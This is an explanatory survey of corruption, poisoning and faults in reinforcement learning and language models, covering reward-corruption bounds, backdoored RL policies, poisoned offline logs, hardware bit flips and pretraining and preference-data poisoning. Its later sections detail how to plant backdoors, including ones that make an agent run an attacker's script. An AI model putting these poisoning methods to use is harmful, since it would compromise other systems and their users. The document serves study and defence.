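Under the best bound, the agent loses about one unit of return for each unit of corruption, ignoring the missing factors, which can be large. One of the learners Wei and colleagues build on has a corruption term proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, the agent could lose 400 units of return or more for each unit of corruption.

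The bound also limits only the total loss, so with $C = 10{,}000$ it would allow an attacker to ruin 10,000 episodes in a row. If an attacker can corrupt 1% of all episodes indefinitely, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the agent may keep losing reward forever.

These bounds are compatible with the recommender attacks, which need little corruption, because the two measure corruption differently. The attacker in the recommender example sees the agent's choice first, and only the rewards actually changed count. Wei and colleagues' attacker has to set the corruption before the agent acts, and $C$ counts the largest change the agent could have met in each round. A rule that lowers B's reward by 0.4 whenever the agent chooses B therefore adds 0.4 to $C$ in every round, even when the agent chooses A. The bound allows a large loss under this rule.

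Guarantees are harder to get when the agent has to generalise across many states. For linear MDPs, Wei and colleagues' efficient algorithm has a bound of $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$, or about 10,000 for $C = 100$. Their algorithm that achieves $\sqrt{T} + C$ is too slow to be practical. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a method in which the designer chooses how much corruption to tolerate. The performance guarantee holds up to that level, but choosing a higher level weakens it even if nobody attacks.

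*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proved a regret bound whose corruption term is $\sqrt{UC}$, which grows more slowly than $C$. The quantity $U$ is smaller when the best action is clearly better than the others. However, Wei and colleagues note that an earlier bound of this form used a different definition of regret, so the new one may not be directly comparable with theirs.

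### Backdoored policies

An attacker plants a backdoor in a policy by adding a trigger to a small share of the training observations and making one target action earn the highest reward whenever the trigger is present. The agent learns to take that action when the trigger appears, as it would learn any other useful rule.

TrojDRL does this by altering actions and rewards while the agent trains. SleeperNets changes the rewards after an episode, when the attacker knows how it turned out. Q-Incept also uses the rewards to learn which actions led to high returns. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced Daze, an attack that requires control of the simulator but no access to rewards. If the agent doesn't take the target action when the trigger appears, the simulator executes random actions for a while, which usually lowers the return. There is no penalty for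 taking the target action.

The table shows how often the trigger produced the target action in agents trained with PPO. The trigger appeared in 0.3% of training steps in the Atari games and 1% in the control tasks.

| Attack | What the attacker alters besides observations | Four Atari games | Three control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Actions and rewards | 88–99% | 20–66% |
| SleeperNets | Rewards | 100% | 0–8% |
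| Q-Incept | Actions and rewards | 99–100% | Not tested |
| Daze | Effects of actions | 98–100% | 92–99% |

TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues made their own adaptations for continuous control. The two attacks' low scores in the last column may therefore reflect these adaptations more than the original attacks.

A backdoor can also work on a physical robot. Rathbun and colleagues trained a wheeled robot in simulation to cross an intersection safely, and the trigger made the real robot accelerate and crash. But physical conditions can weaken a trigger. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), TrojDRL succeeded in 34.5% of trials on real robots and another attack, BadRL, in 57.0%. Camera conditions changed how the trigger looked, and the attacker didn't control the robots' other sensors. A new attack designed for these conditions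 did better than both. When the trigger was absent, the robot still reached its goal in 89.1% of trials.

An ideal backdoor changes a policy's actions only when the trigger is present, so testing the policy in normal episodes can't reveal it. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy chooses the same actions as a clean one, and any set of normal episodes, however large, is equally likely under both. Real backdoored policies come close to this ideal. On the Atari game Q\*bert, unpoisoned agents averaged 17,322 points with a standard deviation of 1,773, and the averages for the four attacks ranged from 17,113 to 18,052.

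Some attacks leave signs, such as a lower normal return. On HalfCheetah, the adapted TrojDRL reduced this return from 1,736 to 604, but a defender would need to know a clean agent's return to notice the drop. Existing defences that remove triggers from observations also need clean data for comparison, which a compromised simulator can't supply. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, although they warn that inspection can miss an attack.

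### Learning from a corrupted log

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past experience, such as recorded drives or a recommender's history. Each entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent's policy no longer affects the data, which removes the feedback loop in the recommender example, but the agent also can't retry an action to check a suspicious entry.

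False next states can do far more damage than false rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a state's value can be as high as 100. In a Q-learning update, a false reward then changes the target by at most 1, while a false next state can change it by up to 99. A false action credits the outcome to something the agent didn't do, and a false state attaches the whole experience to the wrong situation. In either case, a policy that imitates the log learns the wrong response.

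This reasoning doesn't give a fixed ranking, because the damage depends on the size of the errors. *ADG* (2025) notes that offline methods tend to withstand small random errors in reward, and it follows earlier work in making its reward errors thirty times as large. It scales its errors in states and actions to how much those values vary in the log. A comparison of damage under these settings therefore partly reflects the chosen scales.

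RIQL, a method from 2024, makes the learner less sensitive to extreme entries. It puts observations on a common scale, takes a cautious estimate from several trained Q-functions, and replaces the usual squared error with the Huber loss. Under squared error, a target that is wrong by 99 shifts the estimate 99 times as much as one that is wrong by 1. The Huber loss caps this effect, so a few false next states can't dominate training. It offers less protection if an attacker makes many small changes in the same direction.

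ADG uses a diffusion model to try to detect and reconstruct corrupted log entries before training. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) instead looks for network weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Its main tests corrupt 30% of the log, either at random or with PGD. Theoretical analyses often cover corruption in only some parts of each log entry. For example, the analysis in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that an attacker can replace rewards and next states in a fraction of the entries, but that the recorded states and actions are correct.

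An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a log. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested agents that learn by imitating recorded actions. The attacker added a small red patch to some frames in which the driver was already accelerating, so every recorded action stayed correct. Altering 2.31% of the log made the patch trigger acceleration almost every time. Normal reward stayed largely stable until more than 70% of the acceleration frames carried the patch.

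More complicated triggers may be easier to notice. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used a pattern of movement by other vehicles as the trigger and tested poisoning 10% to 40% of the data. Higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but reduced the agent's normal reward. Attackers are also learning to use less poison. *CS-GBA* (2026) poisons only 5% of the log, choosing the entries that matter most to the agent, while an earlier attack, BAFFLE, poisoned 10% and chose entries at random.

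Voting can certify that poisoning a limited number of recorded episodes will not change the chosen action. COPA, a 2022 method, divides the episodes into separate parts, trains a policy on each and lets the policies vote on every action. Suppose 70 of 100 policies vote to brake and 30 vote to accelerate. Each poisoned episode can corrupt only the policy trained on its part, so an attacker who alters 19 episodes can change at most 19 votes, and braking still wins by 51 to 49. This holds even if the observation contains a trigger. However, each policy learns from only a hundredth of the log. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who poisons 1% of a log of 100,000 episodes, because those 1,000 episodes are enough to reach every policy.

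## Hardware, sensor and actuator faults, and recovery from them

Faulty hardware can corrupt a value in an agent's training, much as an attacker does by falsifying a reward. It can also change a trained model's weights, freeze a sensor or break a robot's joint. Some of these errors fade as the system keeps learning, while others persist or spread.

### What one flipped bit does

The common 32-bit format stores a number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the whole number $e$ and the fraction bits stand for a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1, the value is

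$$\pm(1+f) \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

For 0.5, $f$ is 0 and $e$ is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The table shows what happens to 0.5 when a fault flips one bit.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |

In a 32-bit floating-point weight, 23 of the bits are fraction bits, so a random flip usually changes the weight by at most half its size. But flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by $2^{128}$.

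The format reserves $e = 255$ for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined calculations such as infinity minus infinity. Every number from 1 up to but not including 2 has $e = 127$, or 01111111, so flipping the highest exponent bit gives 255. The flip turns 1 into infinity and any other number in that range into NaN.

### How one infinite value spreads

*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim et al., 2026) writes the Q-learning update as a weighted average of the old value and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted best value in the next state. The old value has a weight of $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, so a finite error in it shrinks with each update. With $\alpha = 0.1$, even an error of $10^{38}$ falls below 0.01 after about 875 updates of that entry, provided the values in the next state are right. An infinite value stays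 infinite, because 0.9 times infinity is infinity.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor through states A, B, C and D, and the entry for moving forward from D becomes infinite. The next time the agent steps from C to D, the entry for that step becomes infinite too, because its update uses the maximum entry in D. The same later happens to the step from B to C, and then to the step from A to B. Once B has an infinite entry, stepping backward from C to B makes the entry for that step infinite as well. Both entries in C are then infinite, so the agent can't use them to choose between forward and backward.

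The effect also depends on which of two algebraically identical versions of the formula a programmer uses. The usual textbook version adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the target and the old value to the old value. Once an entry is infinite, the next update in this version subtracts infinity from infinity and produces NaN.

Checking whether a number is greater or less than NaN always returns false. A typical program finds the best action by starting with the first one and switching whenever a later one has a higher value, so it never switches to a later action whose value is NaN, or away from the first action if that action's value is NaN. In the second case, it also takes NaN as the maximum, which then spreads backward as infinity does. Negative infinity spreads less easily, because it can't be the maximum when another action in the same state has a finite value.

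### A traffic light that did not recover

Someone with physical access to a chip can cause such errors deliberately by briefly disturbing its power supply or clock. Slooff and colleagues did this to a microcontroller that used Q-learning to control the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. Its Q-table had 512 entries, covering 256 combinations of queues and two signal phases. The table was already trained, and the controller kept updating it. The researchers disturbed these updates until one entry became infinite, then stopped interfering.

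Accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, which Slooff and colleagues report as a 148-fold increase, and the average queue grew from about 7 vehicles to 35. Neither improved over the 100 episodes of the run. Only about 20 of the 512 table entries, under 4%, ever became infinite, but the faulty controller caused a traffic jam that kept returning it to the queue states with those values. The share of a table that a fault corrupts is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The result comes from three runs on one simulated junction, with similar outcomes in each.

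A controller that had stopped learning was harder to manipulate. Voltage disturbances never reliably made it choose the wrong phase, and in the main test nearly every attempt halted the chip. In Frozen Lake, a small game in which the agent crosses a grid with holes, such attacks did change the actions of a finished policy but left its table intact, so the error ended with the attack. The attacker also had an unrealistic advantage in the experiments, because the chip's software signalled when each targeted calculation began.

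Robust Q-learning, which plans for the worst transition probabilities in a given set, did not help. On Frozen Lake, its updates still produced infinite and NaN values. The method may give some errors a new way to spread, because every update uses the lowest state value in the table. If all the actions in one state had a value of negative infinity, every later update would use that value. Slooff and colleagues did not measure whether errors spread faster.

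They also tested agents that compute Q-values from a small set of weights instead of a table, corrupting one weight at a time. Across three such agents, 127 errors with finite values changed the policy, and the agents recovered from 84 of these within 600 episodes. Another 84 errors, with infinite or NaN values, also changed the policy, and the agents recovered from only 10 of those. In a small deep Q-network, the most damaging faults turned all 340 weights into NaN.

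### Early faults, late faults and stuck bits

Most faults are accidental, and many occur in systems whose number formats cannot represent infinity. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) simulated faults in agents that crossed a grid and in a simulated drone that avoided obstacles. The grid agents stored their values in 8 bits, which limits how much a bit flip can change a value.

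A transient fault early in training did little harm if it flipped few bits, because the agent had time to relearn. Later faults and higher error rates did more damage. After a transient fault in episode 900, agents with a table and agents with a neural network both recovered to a success rate above 95%, but the agents with a table took about twice as many episodes. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the network's more advanced optimisation. The advantage probably depends on the number format, since a network whose weights have all become NaN cannot recover through further training.

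Permanent faults, which hold a bit at 0 or 1 throughout training, were often no worse than transient ones. If stuck bits corrupted the values of a square on the agent's usual route, the agent learned another route. The exception was networks with bits stuck at 1, whose training noticeably failed when 0.2% of bits were stuck. Having up to 0.7% of bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect.

The difference arises because zeros outnumbered ones by about 7 to 1 in the network's weights, so holding a random bit at 1 changes it about 88% of the time, compared with about 12% for holding it at 0. Most weights are also close to zero, and a bit stuck at 1 can make one of them large enough to dominate the output.

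In a trained policy, a fault that affected a single decision had little effect because the agent could correct its course. The same fault in stored values lasted for the whole run and did much more harm. In the drone, faults in the weights did more harm than faults in the camera image, which did the least. The network's last layer was the most vulnerable because its output directly determines the action. The first two layers were more resilient, probably because they use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area.

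The drone's designers could also reduce the risk by choosing a number format with a smaller range. Wan and colleagues compared 16-bit fixed-point formats. Flipping the highest whole-number bit changes a weight by 8 if the format has 4 such bits, and by 512 if it has 10. The drone flew equally well in both formats without faults, but the format with the smaller range was consistently more resilient.

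### Copies, votes and range checks

The classical defence against damaged memory is to keep three copies of the data and use the majority value. Slooff and colleagues applied this to a traffic controller by giving it three Q-tables. The controller chose each action by majority vote among the tables. After each update, it compared the three copies of the new entry and overwrote any copy that differed from the other two.

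Of 200 attempts to corrupt an update, 72 damaged the table, and a vote among its three copies repaired it every time. In the other 128, the chip halted. An attacker can therefore still stop the controller, but operators can notice a halted chip far more easily than a controller that quietly causes a jam. Keeping three copies made each update take about two and a half times as long.

The vote can't correct an error that reaches all three copies of the table. The program reads the reward once and uses it to update all three, so a wrong but finite reward produces three identical wrong entries. Slooff and colleagues inferred this weakness from the code and did not test it on hardware. They also did not test faults in the voting step or in two copies during the same update.

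Wan and colleagues detected implausible values with a check that needs less computation. After training, they recorded the range of values in each layer and widened it by 10%. If a value later fell outside this range, the system skipped the calculations that used it. Skipping a weight has the same effect as setting it to zero, which does little harm when most weights are already close to zero. The check doubled the success rate on the grid and increased the drone's safe flying distance by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time.

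A range check catches huge errors but misses plausible ones. Slooff and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a similar check that would reject infinite and NaN values before they enter the Q-table. Combining such a check with the three copies would protect against more faults than either does alone, but neither would catch a plausible false reward, whether a fault or an attacker caused it.

### Faults in a shared encoder

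Many systems may use copies of one encoder, so a processor error during pretraining affects everyone who downloads the encoder, while a memory fault after deployment affects only the systems on the faulty machine. Engineers call the processor error silent data corruption if the processor doesn't report it.

Large pretraining runs divide each batch among many processors and average their gradients. With 1,000 processors, averaging divides a finite error in one gradient by 1,000. An infinite or NaN value remains after averaging and can corrupt every weight at once. This kind of error is easier to notice because the loss soon becomes NaN, and engineers can then restore an earlier saved copy of the weights. A small finite error may look like ordinary variation between batches, and the saved copies may also contain its effects by the time anyone suspects it.

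Such errors can also spread between images in contrastive learning, because each image serves as a negative for others. If a fault turns one image's representation into NaN, the InfoNCE loss becomes NaN for every image compared with it.

How much a fault in a trained encoder matters depends on the downstream task. Suppose two unrelated images have the representations (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0, and a fault adds 1,000 to the third number of every representation. The similarity of the two images rises above 0.9999, and a search engine that ranks images by similarity would give them all nearly the same score. A linear probe that gives the third number zero weight would make the same decisions as before.

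Moskalenko and colleagues describe two ways to detect damaged weights without labels. One stores a checksum, a short number computed from a group of weights, and reloads a clean copy if the checksum changes. The other computes the contrastive loss on a fixed set of diagnostic data and compares it with its value under normal conditions. The checksum can reveal a changed weight before it has a visible effect, while the loss can also reveal errors in the calculation. Neither helps if the weights were corrupted during pretraining, because the reference value would then come from a damaged model.

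### Relearning after a robot breaks

Voting and checksums can correct a corrupted value, but a robot with a broken leg has to learn a new way to walk. This requires exploration, and agents usually explore less as training goes on. Wan and colleagues therefore made their grid-world agents explore more when the reward fell by more than 25% within 50 episodes. If the reward stayed below half its maximum after exploration had settled at a low level, they treated the fault as permanent, reset exploration to its initial rate and then reduced it more slowly. Almost all transient faults before episode 800 became harmless, but the damage from permanent faults fell by only 10%.

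In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) asked what an agent should keep from before a fault. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, with PPO or SAC, damaged one of its back legs and let it go on learning. The agent could keep or discard its network weights and, independently, its stored experience.

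The table gives the return of agents that kept their weights, immediately after the fault and after 300,000 further steps (about four hours of robot time). The last column shows which stored experience gave SAC the higher return after those steps.

| Damage to the leg | PPO, at once | PPO, later | SAC, at once | SAC, later | Better for SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle almost locked | 1,200 | 2,139 | Under 400 | 2,569 | New experience only |
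| Hip movement restricted | 3,075 | 4,464 | 2,831 | 4,343 | Old and new |
| Half the lower leg missing | 811 | 2,374 | Under 400 | 2,312 | New experience only |
| Lower leg broken but attached | 6,167 | 5,464 | 5,643 | 5,842 | Old and new |

PPO agents did clearly better when they kept their weights. Those that restarted from random weights had returns below 670 after 300,000 steps. For SAC, restarting gave a higher return at first when the ankle was locked or half the leg was missing, because the old policy kept using a joint that no longer helped. After 300,000 steps, the SAC agents that had kept their weights were ahead in those cases too.

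Old experience makes almost no difference to PPO, which discards it after every update. SAC stores up to a million steps, so 300,000 steps after the fault, about 70% of its stored experience still comes from the undamaged robot. That experience can help if the leg still works much as it did before, but it can mislead the agent if the leg doesn't. The evidence for these effects is weaker than the evidence for keeping the weights, because the confidence intervals overlap.

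Retraining can also temporarily reduce performance. With the leg broken but still attached, the PPO agent walked well immediately after the fault but then lost about 11% of its return over the next 300,000 steps. Schoepp and colleagues had reset its learning rate to the initial value, so large updates may have disrupted a gait that was still good. After a mild fault, it may be safer to test the old policy before changing it.

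SAC recovered faster, while PPO generally ended with a higher return. With the locked ankle, SAC needed about 1.2 days of robot time to reach a level that took PPO about 10 days. These times exclude computation. A real robot that practises for days on a damaged leg might also damage itself further.

After a sensor fault, by contrast, PPO did better when it discarded its learned weights. This was tested in a second task, where a robot arm had to reach a target and the best possible return was roughly 0. When a shoulder sensor froze, PPO agents that kept their weights still had a return of −47.5 after 30,000 steps, while agents that started again reached about −24. This is likely because the old policy had learned to rely on the shoulder reading, and PPO's actions varied too little for it to discover a way of moving without it. SAC reached about −23 whether or not it kept its weights. When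 an elbow joint slipped instead, the old PPO weights immediately gave a return of −2.0, compared with −29.2 for new ones.

The best choice therefore depends on what has broken, but Schoepp and colleagues assume that something else has already detected the fault. They also describe a 2015 method by Cully and colleagues that does more of the computation before a fault occurs. It uses a simulator to build a map of many ways to move and how well each should perform. After a fault, the robot tries the most promising ones and updates the map until it finds one that works well enough. Recovery took only minutes, but the method needs a simulator and works best when there are few quantities to vary.

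### Measuring recovery

To measure recovery as well as robustness, Moskalenko and colleagues recommend plotting performance over time and comparing the area under the curve with the area the system would have reached without a fault:

$$R = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{E} \frac{\int_0^{T} C(t)\,dt}{\int_0^{T} C_{\mathrm{nominal}}(t)\,dt}$$

Here $C(t)$ is the performance at time $t$, $C_{\mathrm{nominal}}(t)$ is the normal performance, $T$ is the length of the observation period, and the sum runs over the set $E$ of disturbances.

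Suppose two delivery robots normally make 10 deliveries an hour, and a fault cuts both to 4. One returns to normal after 5 hours and the other after 50. Over 100 hours, the first loses 30 of its 1,000 deliveries and the second loses 300, so $R$ is 0.97 for the first and 0.70 for the second.

However, $R$ doesn't show how deep the drop was. A robot that stopped completely for 3 hours would also lose 30 deliveries and score 0.97. For a drone in flight, the difference between slowing down and stopping could matter more than the average. $R$ also depends on the observation period, $T$. Over 1,000 hours the first robot would score 0.997, and a short observation period would favour SAC over PPO in the locked-ankle test. A report of $R$ should therefore include $T$, the largest drop and the recovery time.

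One high value of $R$ proves little, because the next fault may hit a more important weight. Suppose a system fails a test if $R$ is below 0.9. Moskalenko and colleagues give the number of tests needed to bound the true failure rate:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

With this many independent tests, the engineer can be at least $1-\delta$ confident that the true failure rate is at most $\eta$ above the observed one. If $\eta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05, the engineer needs 600 tests. If 30 of them fail, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 10%. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.01 raises the number of tests to about 15,000.

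Measuring recovery this way is slow. A full SAC run on the damaged Ant took 1.7 days of robot time, so 600 runs would take nearly three years on one robot. Simulators can run tests in parallel, and Moskalenko and colleagues describe a procedure that stops testing early when the failure rate is clearly above or below the limit.

The formula also gives a needlessly high limit when failures are rare. For the traffic controller's 72 repairs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate, while an exact calculation gives about 4%. Both limits apply only to faults like those in the test, which were drawn at random, and not to faults chosen by an attacker who looks for the worst one.

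### When one defence weakens another

Engineers can't assume that the benefits of several defences add up. Moskalenko and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial training made networks more robust to noisy data but reduced the fault tolerance gained from another kind of training, which typically adds faults to the weights so that learned information is spread across them and no single weight becomes critical. One possible explanation is that adversarial training only requires the network to withstand altered inputs, so nothing in it keeps that information spread out.

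Adapting to new conditions can also make a system easier to attack. Moskalenko and colleagues cite another study in which adapting a model to a new kind of data without labels made it less resistant to adversarial inputs. They found almost no research that combined types of disturbance, so conflicts like these may be more common than the published examples suggest.

Detectors can also interfere with recovery. Noise, attacks or faults make methods for detecting changes in the environment unreliable, so an agent may misjudge what has happened and keep the wrong part of its experience. An attacker who lowers the rewards could trigger the method of Wan and colleagues, making a healthy agent explore when it should be using what it knows.

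Continued learning involves a similar trade-off. It let the damaged robots walk again, but it also let one infinite value spread through the traffic controller's table. An engineer could freeze the policy during normal operation and allow learning only after a confirmed fault. This would shorten the period in which a faulty update could do lasting damage, but the agent would no longer adapt to gradual changes such as joint wear.

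## Models pretrained by self-supervision and then trained by reinforcement

A modern language model learns in stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example conversations, and a final stage rewards the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Poisoned web text can harm users only if its effect lasts through the later stages, which also have their own weaknesses.

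### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model this is a lot of text, so larger models seemed safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

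The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. With three runs per setting and some extra variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models in total.

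The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

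One likely reason is that the trigger appears only in poisoned documents, so a larger clean corpus adds no examples of the trigger followed by ordinary prose. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution. But in a second experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

Damage to a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\epsilon$ of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, which was roughly

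$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

If training were a smooth problem, the exponent $a$ would be 2, because the poison would shift the best weights in proportion to $\epsilon$, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that shift. Halder and colleagues instead found non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. They derive such exponents in a simplified model with rare, extreme examples, and treat the link to real language models as a hypothesis. In either case, the damage depends on the poison's share of the text, so adding clean text dilutes the poison.

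In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later work supports a fixed count, but not the number 250. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, which are requests to outside software. Across 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. It became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed and was not apparent from the training loss.

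### From a web page to the training set

Anthropic also argues that attackers were limited less by the number of documents they needed than by the difficulty of getting any into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that difficulty for comments on public web pages. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites. Of about 182,000 sampled pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters of one openly documented pipeline:

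$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The true number could be much higher, because many sites block automated posting and other developers filter their data differently.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted claims, such as a statement that one car brand is better than another. The result with 250 documents involved gibberish poison, which rewriting would probably remove.

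### Which effects survive later training

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoor survives safety training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that makes models produce gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the large models were trained on less text than is usual for their size. That year, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they hadn't planted the backdoors during pretraining.

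Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous backdoor through every stage. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that issues commands to a computer. The later training used only clean data and had three parts:

1. SFT on general conversations and command-line tasks.
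2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one.
3. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that makes several attempts at a task and reinforces those scoring above the group's average.

The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own request might include. The table shows attack success after all three parts of the later training, averaged over three runs.

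| Model size | Company path: at least once in 32 attempts | Company path: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If the 4-billion model had a 1.8% chance of obeying the rare string on every prompt, it would obey at least once in 32 attempts on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a small share of prompts.

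Ordinary tests would miss this backdoor. Without a trigger, the trained agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on standard benchmarks matched those of clean models. Testing before SFT wouldn't reliably reveal it either. With the company path, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.3% to 85% across runs after pretraining, and averaged 92.0% after SFT. DPO and GRPO hardly changed the success rate.

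The poison worked best when documents stated in ordinary prose what the trigger should lead to. Documents that imitated conversations containing the attack had a success rate of only 3.2% on the 4-billion-parameter model with the company path. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of response, while a rule learned as fact remains available, though they didn't test this directly. Because ordinary prose can carry the poison, removing text that looks like a conversation won't be enough to stop the attack.

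These experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs. With 50,000 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Neither a fixed count nor a steady increase with size explains this pattern, but each figure comes from a single run. With the same trigger and 2,500 documents, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model.

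Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They planted preferences between rival companies in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining shifted the models' preferences by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean SFT, 7.4 points of the shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues' models each learned from 40 question-and-answer pairs, repeated many times, whereas Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles. Graf and colleagues also gave larger models more text, while Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Neither study included a model near the size of current commercial ones, so extrapolating either trend to that size is risky.

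Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, because nobody can remove ordinary file paths from users' requests. Developers can isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, restrict it to approved commands or ask a person to confirm risky ones. *SilentCall* reports a series of checks that caught every malicious tool call in its test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms.

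### Poisoned feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If $r$ is the reward model's score, $y^+$ the answer people preferred and $y^-$ the other answer, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. With scores of 3 and 1, the reward model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If an attacker swaps the two labels, the loss becomes 2.13, and training moves the scores in the wrong direction. An attacker who does this only for prompts containing a trigger gets a reward model that favours harmful answers when the trigger is present.

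Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned preferences could plant a backdoor, so that a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Later work found DPO more vulnerable than PPO. DPO trains the language model directly on the poisoned pairs. In PPO, the poisoned pairs must first corrupt the reward model, and the policy must then find the answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

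Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks on more than one stage of post-training. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples in SFT (2%) made models obey over 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean DPO or PPO afterwards reduced that rate to nearly zero. The next table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model when the attacker could also poison the DPO data.

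| Poisoned share of SFT refusals | Poisoned share of DPO pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed total of poisoning between the training stages works better than using it all in one. But the percentages refer to different data sets, so equal total percentages don't mean equal numbers of examples or equal effort. The result was clearer with PPO. Poisoning only the SFT data or only the reward model had almost no effect, while poisoning both succeeded on the larger models but not on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

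They also say that clean preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor, but one of their own experiments suggests it may do more. When they placed a clean DPO stage between the poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model, the attack largely failed. If the backdoor had only been dormant, the poisoned reward model should have been able to revive it, as it did without the clean stage.

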